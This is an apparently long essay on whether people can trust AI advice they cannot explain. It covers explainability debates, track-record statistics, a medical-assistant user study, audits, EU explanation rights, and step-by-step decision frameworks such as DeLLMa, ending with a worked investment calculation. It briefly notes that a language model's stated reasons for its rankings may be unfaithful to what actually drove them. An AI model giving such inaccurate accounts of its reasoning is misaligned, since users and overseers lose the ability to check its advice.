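Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although how it works is still uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs to argue that medicine has long relied on evidence that a treatment works, whether or not anyone can explain how. Convincing theories about treatments have often turned out to be wrong. Requiring every system to be explainable could therefore lead hospitals to choose an explainable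 system over a more accurate one.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, say such a record should include tests of whether the software works as intended and matches the real world, checks that small changes don't upset its results, a history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. None of this requires anyone to follow the computation. But their conclusion is only about whether to believe the algorithm's results, not whether to act on them. A patient may have good reason to believe an algorithm's estimate that an operation has a 60% chance of success, and still reasonably refuse the operation.

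A model with a good record can also have learned a dangerous rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. A simpler system, trained on the same records, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Treating them at home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network.

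A defender of London's view can reply that the project tested the wrong thing, because it measured how well the network predicted deaths under existing care, whereas a drug trial compares patients who get the treatment with patients who don't. A trial of the network's advice might well have exposed the problem, but it would have put patients with asthma at risk, while reading the simpler system's rule exposed it safely. Understanding how a system works is therefore most valuable before it has a relevant record, or when collecting one would be dangerous.

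In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because then it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and readers don't know which. She recommends models that people can read in full. One of her examples predicts rearrest within two years for defendants who are men aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or have more than three prior offenses. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses far more information. A defendant could also check them by hand and notice if a clerk had entered the wrong number of offenses.

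Rudin's evidence is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offenses. Her argument is therefore most convincing for decisions that recur in the same form, such as bail and loans. People ask assistants about almost anything, in their own words, and nobody has built a general language model whose rules a person can read. Someone wondering whether to leave a job to care for a parent is unlikely to find a readable model of that choice, so if they relied only on readable models, they would have to do without the assistant.

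Human advisers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics often hold machines to a higher standard than people. People accept a judge's account of her reasons without asking for a description of her brain activity, although psychologists have found that such accounts often miss what influenced a decision. The paper concludes that people should normally require only the same kind of reasons for an algorithm's decision.

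People don't rely on a human adviser's reasons alone. A financial adviser can lose a license or face a lawsuit. An adviser's bad habit also harms only that adviser's clients, while a model that advises millions of people can repeat one mistake in all their conversations. Models are also much easier to test than people, since researchers can give a model a thousand cases in an afternoon. It therefore seems fair to test assistants more rigorously than human advisers, even if they need not explain their advice any better.

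### How long a record has to be

Uncertainty makes a track record much slower to build. Suppose two advisers help people choose between two options, and the option that is the better bet turns out best 70% of the time. The first adviser always recommends the better bet. The second does so only three times in four, so the second adviser's recommendation turns out best this often:

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%

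If people could see which option had been the better bet, 11 decisions would be enough to tell the advisers apart, because the second has only a 4% chance of getting 11 in a row right. But people see only how things turned out, so they have to tell an adviser who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. The standard formula for the number of decisions needed is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 181

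The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the adviser's true rate is 60%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rate is 70%. At one major decision a month, collecting enough decisions for this test would take 15 years. To compare two assistants when neither rate is known, a person would need about 356 decisions for each.

Detecting rare but serious mistakes also requires a long record. An assistant that gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 cases. A tester therefore needs about 300 cases with no dangerous advice to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

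A record this long has to come from testing or from many users. Pooling cases works only if the decisions are comparable. An assistant that is right 75% of the time on common questions and 50% on unusual ones will score 70% overall if four fifths of the questions are common, and that figure would mislead anyone with an unusual question. The cases must also be largely independent. If 180 people ask in the same month whether to buy a house, one fall in prices could make the same advice wrong for nearly all of them. The model also has to stay the same, or at least similar, while the record builds up. A useful record would include calibration as well as the share of right answers.

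### Testing the model without its users

Even a large and careful test can mislead if it leaves out the people who will use the assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to act out medical scenarios, such as that of a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

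The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and had language models play the patients in simulated conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better at choosing an action than the control group, and were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

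The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete message, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. When the replies included the right condition, people often left it out of their answers. The replies contained an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were only slightly better than chance at choosing among them. In one case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model's replies advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

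Medical exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted these results. On some scenarios, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using the models answered correctly. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their performance on a scenario was a poor predictor of how well people would do on it.

The models date from 2024, and a current assistant might ask better questions and give more consistent advice. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap. The participants were also acting out their symptoms, and real patients might describe theirs more fully, though the control group was acting too. Despite these limits, the study shows that a model's score can be a poor guide to how well its users will do. The record that matters to a user compares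 people who had the assistant with similar people who did not.

### Being right every time

Most test scores report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models are right every time. The test has 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four that vary the details or wording of the same task. The consistency score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a set correctly on each of four tries, which means 16 right answers out of 16.

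The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. The models also differed more in consistency than in single-try accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency, with a small part of the gap due to refusals to answer. Single-try scores can therefore understate how different two assistants would seem to someone who uses them every day.

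Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. The top five models were right 96.9% of the time on average. If a model with that accuracy made mistakes at random, it would have only about a 60% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. The actual figure was much higher because the mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries.

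Rewording a question may expose a mistake that repeating it would not. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a set of four questions, it usually still answered three of them correctly on every try.

These scores probably exaggerate how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one earlier model had gotten it wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only sets, the nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97%. People who answered the original questions without a calculator or other tools were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody tested whether these people would be right 16 times in a row.

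The test also provides little evidence about advice under uncertainty. The researchers wrote questions about judging what is likely from evidence, but none passed the quality checks. Each remaining question has one right answer, unlike many requests for advice. The study supports the more modest point that a track record should show how often an assistant's advice stays the same when the facts have not changed.

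### What companies disclose

Anyone who wants to build a pooled record needs to know which model people used, what they asked and what happened next. Companies have most of this information but publish little of it. Wan and colleagues found that the use of models after release was among the topics developers disclosed least about.

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, and the companies have since released better models than the ones it covered. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models covered. A year later, Kelly and colleagues were testing GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports to the index, and the index team compiled the reports on the other six,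 including Anthropic.

Disclosure can fall quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta's transparency score dropped from 60 to 31 in a year, though the index also changed its criteria. Customers may influence how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Part of the gap may exist because a business can make disclosure a condition of a contract, while someone who signs up for a chat app can only accept the terms or go elsewhere.

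The index measures what a company reveals, so a high score would not show that its assistant gives good advice. A company could score well by disclosing in great detail that its model is unreliable. Disclosure helps users only if someone with the necessary expertise uses it to test the assistant and publishes the results.

### Outside auditors

Auditors can examine material that a company won't publish. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open the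 possibility of turning these steps into law.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The promises remain voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the government announced no way to enforce them.

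The accord also doesn't guarantee the quality of the audits. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) points out that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or limit the audit to a few of them, and still keep its promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules might bring her business, but the accord's text supports her objection.

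Even a rigorous audit under the accord might not help someone who wants advice. Duball describes controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and that keep it from hacking into other systems. An assistant could satisfy all of these controls and still give poor advice about pensions. To support trust in advice, an audit would have to examine how well people decide with the assistant's help, and users would have to see the results, but the accord doesn't require either.

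### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but most of them apply when an organization uses AI to make a decision about someone. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for screening job applicants, judging whether people are creditworthy and prioritizing emergency patients. Three of its articles come closest to the concerns about opaque advice:

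- Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret and use the output properly. The instructions must cover accuracy and known limitations.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. As the research on bonuses for checking suggests, this kind of attention is costly to maintain when mistakes are rare.
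- Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It applies if an organization used the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of August 2, 2026, appears to stand. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

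None of the three articles normally applies when someone asks a general assistant for advice. Asking the assistant about a loan does not make it high-risk, because that classification depends on the purpose its provider intended. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so the user is not entitled to the instructions under Article 13. Article 86 applies only to decisions made by an organization, and here the user makes the decision.

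The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a similar gap. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

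This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. An assistant's recommendation to take a loan is not such a decision, because the user is free to ignore it. In an earlier case, about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court's reasoning probably doesn't extend to a user who always follows an assistant's advice, because the lender used the score to decide about somebody else, whereas the user asked for the advice themselves.

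A person can have a right to an explanation from the bank that refuses them a loan but not from the assistant that recommended applying for it. Users of an assistant have some weaker rights, which don't cover the reasons for a recommendation. The AI Act requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, and to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which can include saved conversations.

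Even without a legal right to the kind of explanation the court suggested, users can look for one by varying one fact, such as their income, and comparing the advice over several conversations.

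## Frameworks that lay out a decision step by step

Varying one fact at a time shows whether it affects an assistant's advice, but it doesn't show the user a calculation. Some researchers have therefore built assistants that write down the uncertain facts, their probabilities and the value of each outcome, and leave the final sum to an ordinary program. A user who disagreed with the advice could look for the number responsible. This property, called auditability, lets a person inspect each step of a decision and find the one that went wrong.

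*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), short for "decision-making large language model assistant," describes an early system of this kind. Its results come from models that are long out of date, but researchers still build on its design or try to repair it in later systems.

### How DeLLMa chooses a crop

In the main test, a California farmer with ten acres asks which fruit to plant to earn the most next year. The model receives a summary of a September 2021 US Department of Agriculture report, along with average prices and yields. Apples yielded 19,000 pounds an acre at $0.244 a pound, or $4,636 an acre. Avocados yielded 2.87 tons an acre at $2,430 a ton, or about $6,974 an acre.

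DeLLMa then goes through four steps.

1. The language model lists the unknown factors. For apples and avocados there are six: the climate, supply chain disruptions, and changes in the price and yield of each fruit. Each factor has three possible values, such as a rise, no change or a fall. One complete combination of values is called a state, so there are 3⁶ = 729 states. With all seven fruits in the study there are 16 factors and about 43 million states.
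2. The model describes how likely each value is, using one of six phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely." A program replaces each phrase with a fixed number and scales the numbers so that they add up to 1.
3. The program draws states at random according to these probabilities and pairs each one with every crop, so that all the crops face the same futures. The model ranks these pairs from best to worst for the farmer, in batches of 32. The program turns the rankings into utilities.
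4. The program averages the utilities for each crop and recommends the crop with the highest average.

GPT-4, the model in most of the experiments, called a rise in the avocado price "likely," no change "somewhat likely" and a fall "unlikely." If the program replaced these phrases with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the probabilities would be 47%, 40% and 13%. The probability of a whole state is the product of the probabilities of its values:

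π(state) = π₁(value of factor 1) × π₂(value of factor 2) × … × πₖ(value of factor k)

This formula treats the factors as independent, which they aren't. A drought that reduces the avocado harvest also tends to raise the price. Liu and colleagues assumed independence to keep the computation simple.

The model never states a utility as a number. DeLLMa infers the utilities with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for scoring items that people have compared in pairs. It assumes that each item has a hidden score, and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

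P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Uᵢ − Uⱼ))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher item a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A ranking of 32 items contains 496 pairs, and the program looks for the scores that make all the observed results most probable. Consecutive batches share some items, which puts their scores on a common scale. Another version of DeLLMa uses only the fact that the top item beat the other 31, in case the model's lower rankings are mostly noise.

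The expected utility of planting crop a is then a simple average over the sampled states, where S is the set of samples and U(θ, a) is the utility of crop a in state θ:

U(a) ≈ (1 / |S|) × Σ U(θ, a)

The program doesn't need to multiply by the probabilities again, because likely states already appear more often in the sample. With three samples and invented utilities, the calculation would look like this:

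| Sampled state | Apples | Avocados |
|---|---|---|
| Drought, avocado price rises | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Drought, avocado yield falls | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Milder weather, avocado price and yield fall | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.23 |

DeLLMa would recommend avocados. The full version used 64 samples for each crop. A farmer who thought the climate forecast was too pessimistic could change it and run the program again, which isn't possible with a paragraph of advice.

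### What the rankings leave out

The weakest part of the design is how it gets utilities. The model ranks results as if they had already happened, and such rankings don't show attitude to risk. In the venture example, the risk-neutral adviser and the cautious one both rank $28,000 above $20,000 and $20,000 above $12,000. They give opposite advice because they disagree about the size of the differences in utility, which a ranking doesn't include.

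The differences between the Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably a model prefers one outcome to another, not how much more it values that outcome. A model that always prefers more money will choose the larger sum as consistently when the difference is $100 as when it is $50,000. If its choices are perfectly consistent, the best-fitting gap between two items grows without limit, so the fitting procedure has to limit it. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which fits the same formula to models' choices about health services, keeps every score between −10 and 10 and penalizes large ones. It also adds a term for the order in which the options appear, since a model may favor whichever comes first.

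The method also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that real comparisons often violate this. A single ranking is always transitive, but rankings from different batches can contradict each other, and the fitted scores don't show these contradictions because they average over them.

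Even with perfect scores, the ranking would still come from a language model. DeLLMa asks the model to explain each ranking, but that explanation may be as unfaithful as any other. Confining the opacity to one step is an improvement, but that step determines what the farmer is assumed to want. As described earlier, models often judge other people's preferences inconsistently.

### The results from 2024

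DeLLMa chose the best crop in 73.3% of 120 problems, compared with 33.3% for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. In a similar test with stocks, the figures were 64.2% and 35.0%. DeLLMa used the older GPT-4 at its best setting, while o1-preview simply received the question. The costs were similar, at $0.09 to $0.37 per problem for DeLLMa and $0.21 for o1-preview.

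The 120 crop problems provide much less evidence than 120 independent problems would. They are all the possible sets of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year. A system that knew only which of the seven fruits was best would solve the 63 problems that include it. If it guessed at random on the other 57, it would average about 69% overall, close to DeLLMa's score. Guessing at random on every problem would average about 30%, so o1-preview did little better than chance. The 120 stock problems also came from just seven stocks in a single month, December 2023. The results are therefore roughly equivalent to one good ranking of fruits and one of stocks.

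Liu and colleagues also scored choices by their outcomes instead of by whether they were good decisions. One problem offered a choice between apples and grapefruit. At the prices and yields in the prompt, grapefruit earned about $11,119 an acre, more than twice as much as apples. GPT-4 did this calculation when asked directly and chose grapefruit. The researchers counted that as wrong because apples earned more the next year, although nothing in the prompt made such a reversal likely.

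DeLLMa chose apples, but its published reasoning for this problem is poor. In the scenario it ranked highest, apples were planted in a year when the price and yield of grapefruit both rose. Apples could earn more that year only if their price more than doubled, yet the explanation called them "a more reliable choice." A careful reader can find this mistake because DeLLMa displays the scenario, but the accuracy score still counts the answer as a success.

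Liu and colleagues also tested whether the rankings matched human preferences. GPT-4's rankings matched the human judgments on 70.4% of pairs, and the human judges agreed with each other on 77.5%. The judges were the paper's own authors, who were estimating what a hypothetical farmer would prefer. They knew how the system was supposed to work, and none had a farm at stake. The result shows that the rankings seemed sensible to informed readers, but not that they would match a particular user's preferences.

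A more serious problem for auditability appeared in an experiment that replaced the model's forecasts with ones that gave equal probability to a rise, no change and a fall.

| Model | Correct with its own forecasts | Correct with uniform forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3 | 40.8% | 32.5% |

The difference was two problems out of 120 for GPT-4 and Gemini, and ten for Claude. GPT-4's forecasts were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.062, but the recommendations apparently hardly depended on them. The displayed probabilities may not determine the choice, in which case a farmer who studied them would be checking the wrong thing. Alternatively, the forecasts may already have been close to uniform, or changes in individual recommendations may have canceled out in the average. A user can test this for one decision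 by changing a probability and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

According to Liu and colleagues, knowing why a model made a decision helps build trust and makes it easier to improve the faulty parts. Their experiments had no users, so they could not test whether people trusted DeLLMa more, found its mistakes, or made better decisions with it.

### Repairing the probabilities

DeLLMa's fixed numbers for words like "likely" are arbitrary, and its factors are independent. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, address both problems. Their system describes a case by a set of yes-or-no factors, such as whether a loan applicant has a stable job. It asks the language model how likely approval would be for up to 256 combinations of these factors. From the verbal answers it estimates the number behind each phrase and the weight of each factor at the same time. The core of the resulting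 formula is:

P(approval) = σ(α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + …)

Each f is a factor with a value of 1 or 0, each β is that factor's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The full version also has terms for pairs of factors that matter more, or less, in combination. When some facts about an applicant are missing, the language model fills them in together, so that, for example, a high income tends to come with a stable job.

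A user can edit the weights directly. In one example, setting the weight of credit history to zero raised an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. A zero weight ensures that credit history is ignored, whereas a model given a written instruction to ignore it may still take it into account.

Across five datasets, IDEA scored 78.6% with a 32-billion-parameter model, while GPT-5.2 scored 77.9%. The small difference suggests that IDEA's formula, which a person can read, is about as accurate as a strong model. But the fitting uses only the language model's own answers. It makes the words consistent with one another without checking them against real loans, so a mistake that runs through all the answers would end up in the weights. The method also assumes that the list of factors is complete.

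### Taking the preferences from the user

DeLLMa infers preferences from a one-line goal, while *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from a longer description in the user's own words. In one version, a language model turns the description into a weight for each attribute, such as price or travel time, and a program uses the weights to find the highest-scoring option. The model then reviews that option in full, criticizes it and revises the weights, and the cycle repeats. Another version is a tournament in which the model picks a winner from each of several random batches and then chooses among the winners.

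The researchers tested both versions on flights, headphones and university exam schedules. For each task, one experienced person wrote a description and ranked 11 to 16 of the options. Both versions generally did at least as well as the simpler automatic methods, such as having the model rank everything at once.

Weights work badly when a user has a firm limit. A buyer who will pay no more than $100 would reject an item at $101, but a weighted sum would score it only slightly below the same item at $99. When Jovine and colleagues removed such limits from the headphones task, the version with weights improved considerably, while the tournament did about equally well with or without them. An investor who must keep $15,000 for a medical bill also has a firm limit.

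Four other people also read each description and tried to choose what the writer would want. Some chose very well, but many picked something the writer had not ranked at all. A description of a few sentences may not contain enough information to identify a person's preferences, however capable the reader.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks questions to learn what the user cares about. It keeps 200 guesses, each with a probability, and picks the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Suppose it has two guesses, a cautious investor and a growth-minded one, and gives them equal probability. It asks the user to choose between a safe portfolio and a risky one. Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a cautious investor would choose the safe portfolio and a 35% chance that a growth-minded investor would. If the user chooses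 the safe portfolio, the probability of "cautious" rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.35), or about 68%.

GUIDE also accepts firm rules, which exclude options, and it logs every answer. Its starting guesses come from a survey of US investors, so a user's age may influence the early advice. The developer can read each guess as an English sentence and edit or delete it.

GUIDE quickly found good portfolios in simulations of five types of investor, with 50 runs for each type. After five questions, its average regret (the shortfall in utility compared with the best available option) was 0.038, more than 90% lower than that of two earlier systems. For some investors, its regret then rose as it asked more questions.

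A language model played all the investors, and their preferences were fixed and had exactly the form GUIDE assumes. Real people contradict themselves, get tired of questions and sometimes change their minds because of what they are asked. Tiwari and colleagues say tests with people should come next.

### Finding out how much rests on guesses

A neat calculation can make a guess look like a fact, which Mishra (2026), in *YUKTI*, calls "mimicry of computation." In his system, a language model sets up the problem and conventional software solves it. Every number has a label showing whether it is the user's input, an assumption by the model, or an outside benchmark, and each uncertain number also has a range.

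The program then varies the numbers within their ranges, thousands of times if necessary, and counts how often each option remains a sensible choice. An option that remains sensible in 95% of these trials doesn't depend much on the guesses, unlike one that does so in only 50%. The program can also change the formula, for example by assuming that extra spending brings diminishing returns, because a wrong formula may do more damage than a wrong number.

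In simulations where the original formula was wrong, choosing a surviving option often reduced regret by more than 90% compared with trusting single numbers. On 41,188 real marketing decisions, the advantage was 4%. The real data is the better guide to what users might gain, though it came from a single field where decisions are numerous and similar.

### Guarding against bad outcomes

Some newer methods replace expected utility with a promise about how often things will go badly. They use conformal prediction, a technique that produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. A program uses past cases to decide how large the sets must be to contain the true outcome, for example, 95% of the time. A cautious decision-maker then looks at the worst outcome in the set for each action, and chooses the action whose worst outcome is best:

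chosen action = the a that maximizes min U(a, y), over all outcomes y in the set

A decision method can meet a 95% guarantee overall even if one of its actions often turns out badly. Suppose a hospital sends 900 patients home, of whom 2% do badly, and operates on 100, of whom 30% do badly. Only 48 of the 1,000 patients do badly, which is under 5%, but the rate for surgery is far higher. The method in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. On two real-world datasets, it came much closer to the promised rate for each action than earlier methods did, without losing much utility.

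The worst-case rule itself reflects a strong preference for caution. If the venture has a 10% chance of failing, a 95% set must normally include failure. The worst result of investing is then $12,000, so someone following the rule keeps the $20,000, even if success would pay a million dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious about money, though some people might be about surgery.

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, compared the expected-utility and worst-case rules on tasks where experts disagree. In one task, a model wrote 32 possible replies to a student who had made a mistake in mathematics, without knowing which teaching strategy was right, and a program picked one reply. Choosing by expected utility raised the average quality score from 0.858 to 0.892, while choosing by the worst case lowered it to 0.809. The worst-case rule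 covered sets that contained 77% of all the strategies on average, including poor ones that probably didn't apply. On reviews of scientific papers, both rules usually helped, but expected utility was more dependable.

Conformal methods also need many past cases that resemble the new one. A hospital may have them, but someone considering a friend's venture almost certainly doesn't.

### Declining outside the model

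An assistant should sometimes decline to answer, and the cutoff formula from the dropout example gives the point at which it should. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing, the assistant should answer only when its confidence, c, is high enough:

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

If a mistake is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decide whether to answer. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

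The researchers then used code to make the decision for the models by applying the formula to their stated confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still below zero, so a program that declined every question would have done better. The models were too confident, which a correct rule can't fix. Newer models may need the rule less, since GPT-5.4 followed stated costs closely in the triage study described earlier.

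### A procedure for the $20,000 choice

None of these systems covers a whole personal decision, but parts of them can be combined. The procedure below does this for the investor with $20,000 who can put $8,000 into a friend's venture. No experiment has tested the whole procedure on people, and some steps have much stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Probabilities with sources | Forecasting tournaments, and experiments that gave people links; no test of labels for assumptions with users |
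| Utilities taken from the user | Tiwari and colleagues, with simulated investors; Jovine and colleagues, with one person per task and no uncertainty |
| Calculation in ordinary code | Liu and colleagues, on crops and stocks; Daheim and Gurevych, on tutoring and reviews |
| Sensitivity check | Mishra, on simulations and marketing data |
| Saved record | None that measured whether users find mistakes |
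| Rule for declining | Wang and colleagues, on exam questions |

Before consulting the assistant, the investor writes down their own estimate of the chance of success and how much they can afford to lose, so that its advice doesn't influence either figure. The assistant then collects the numbers and labels each one. The $20,000 in savings is given. The friend's claim that success would double the money is an assumption until there is a contract. A 60% chance of success counts as a benchmark only if it comes from records of similar ventures. If the assistant supplies a probability, someone should check how accurate its probabilities have been on such questions. Yamin and colleagues likewise advise testing these probabilities instead of assuming that they represent what the model believes. The investor may end up with a range of estimates, such as 50% to 70%.

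The next step is to find out how the investor feels about risk. The assistant could ask, "What guaranteed total would be exactly as good to you as a coin toss between $28,000 and $12,000?" One common family of utility functions has a single number, r, for caution:

U(w) = w^(1−r) / (1 − r), or ln w when r = 1

Each answer to the question corresponds to a value of r, which implies a minimum chance of success for the $8,000 stake.

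| Guaranteed total | r | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 (risk-neutral) | 50.0% |
| $18,330 | 1 (logarithmic) | 60.3% |
| $16,800 | 2 | 70.0% |
| $15,600 | 3 | 78.4% |

The chance needed varies by 28 percentage points across this range of fairly ordinary attitudes. The investor's answer may therefore matter more than any improvement in the forecast, and the assistant can't look it up. One answer is not very reliable, so the assistant should ask again with different amounts and point out any contradiction.

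Suppose the investor answers about $18,330, which makes the logarithmic rule appropriate. The earlier hand calculation then takes only a few lines of Python, with wealth in thousands of dollars:

```
from math import log
p = 0.60
invest = p * log(28) + (1 - p) * log(12)   # 2.993
keep = log(20)                             # 2.996
```

Anyone who knows a little programming can check this, and it gives the same result every time. The language model fills in the numbers, and the user can see all of them.

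The program narrowly favors keeping the money, and the sensitivity check shows how narrowly. The two options are equally good when p ln 28 + (1 − p) ln 12 = ln 20, which gives:

p = ln(20/12) / ln(28/12) = 0.511 / 0.847 = 60.3%

The advice changes from keeping the money to investing it if the chance of success is 60.3% instead of 60%, and no forecast of a friend's business is that precise. If every probability from 50% to 70% is equally plausible, keeping the money is better in 51% of cases and investing in 49%. The expected utility stays the same because the average probability is still 60%, but the near-even split shows that the advice not to invest depends almost entirely on a guess about the chance of success.

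The guess also matters. Investing when the true chance is 50% is as bad for this person as losing about $1,670 for certain, and refusing when it is 70% is as bad as losing about $1,715.

A useful check also varies the options. If the friend accepts $4,000, the best of the three choices depends on the chance of success as follows:

| Chance of success | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 55.0% | Keep everything |
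| 55.0% to 65.1% | Invest $4,000 |
| Above 65.1% | Invest $8,000 |

The smaller stake is best in the middle half of the plausible range and never much worse than the best option in the rest. At 50% it is about $404 worse than keeping everything, and at 70% about $464 worse than investing $8,000.

The program should save the numbers, their labels, the investor's answers, the code, the date and the version of the model. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) argues that separating the information from the rule that picks an action lets people trace a failure to one or the other. If the venture fails, the investor can check the record to see whether the 60% had any basis or a reasonable bet lost. Without the record, they are likely to judge the advice by the result.

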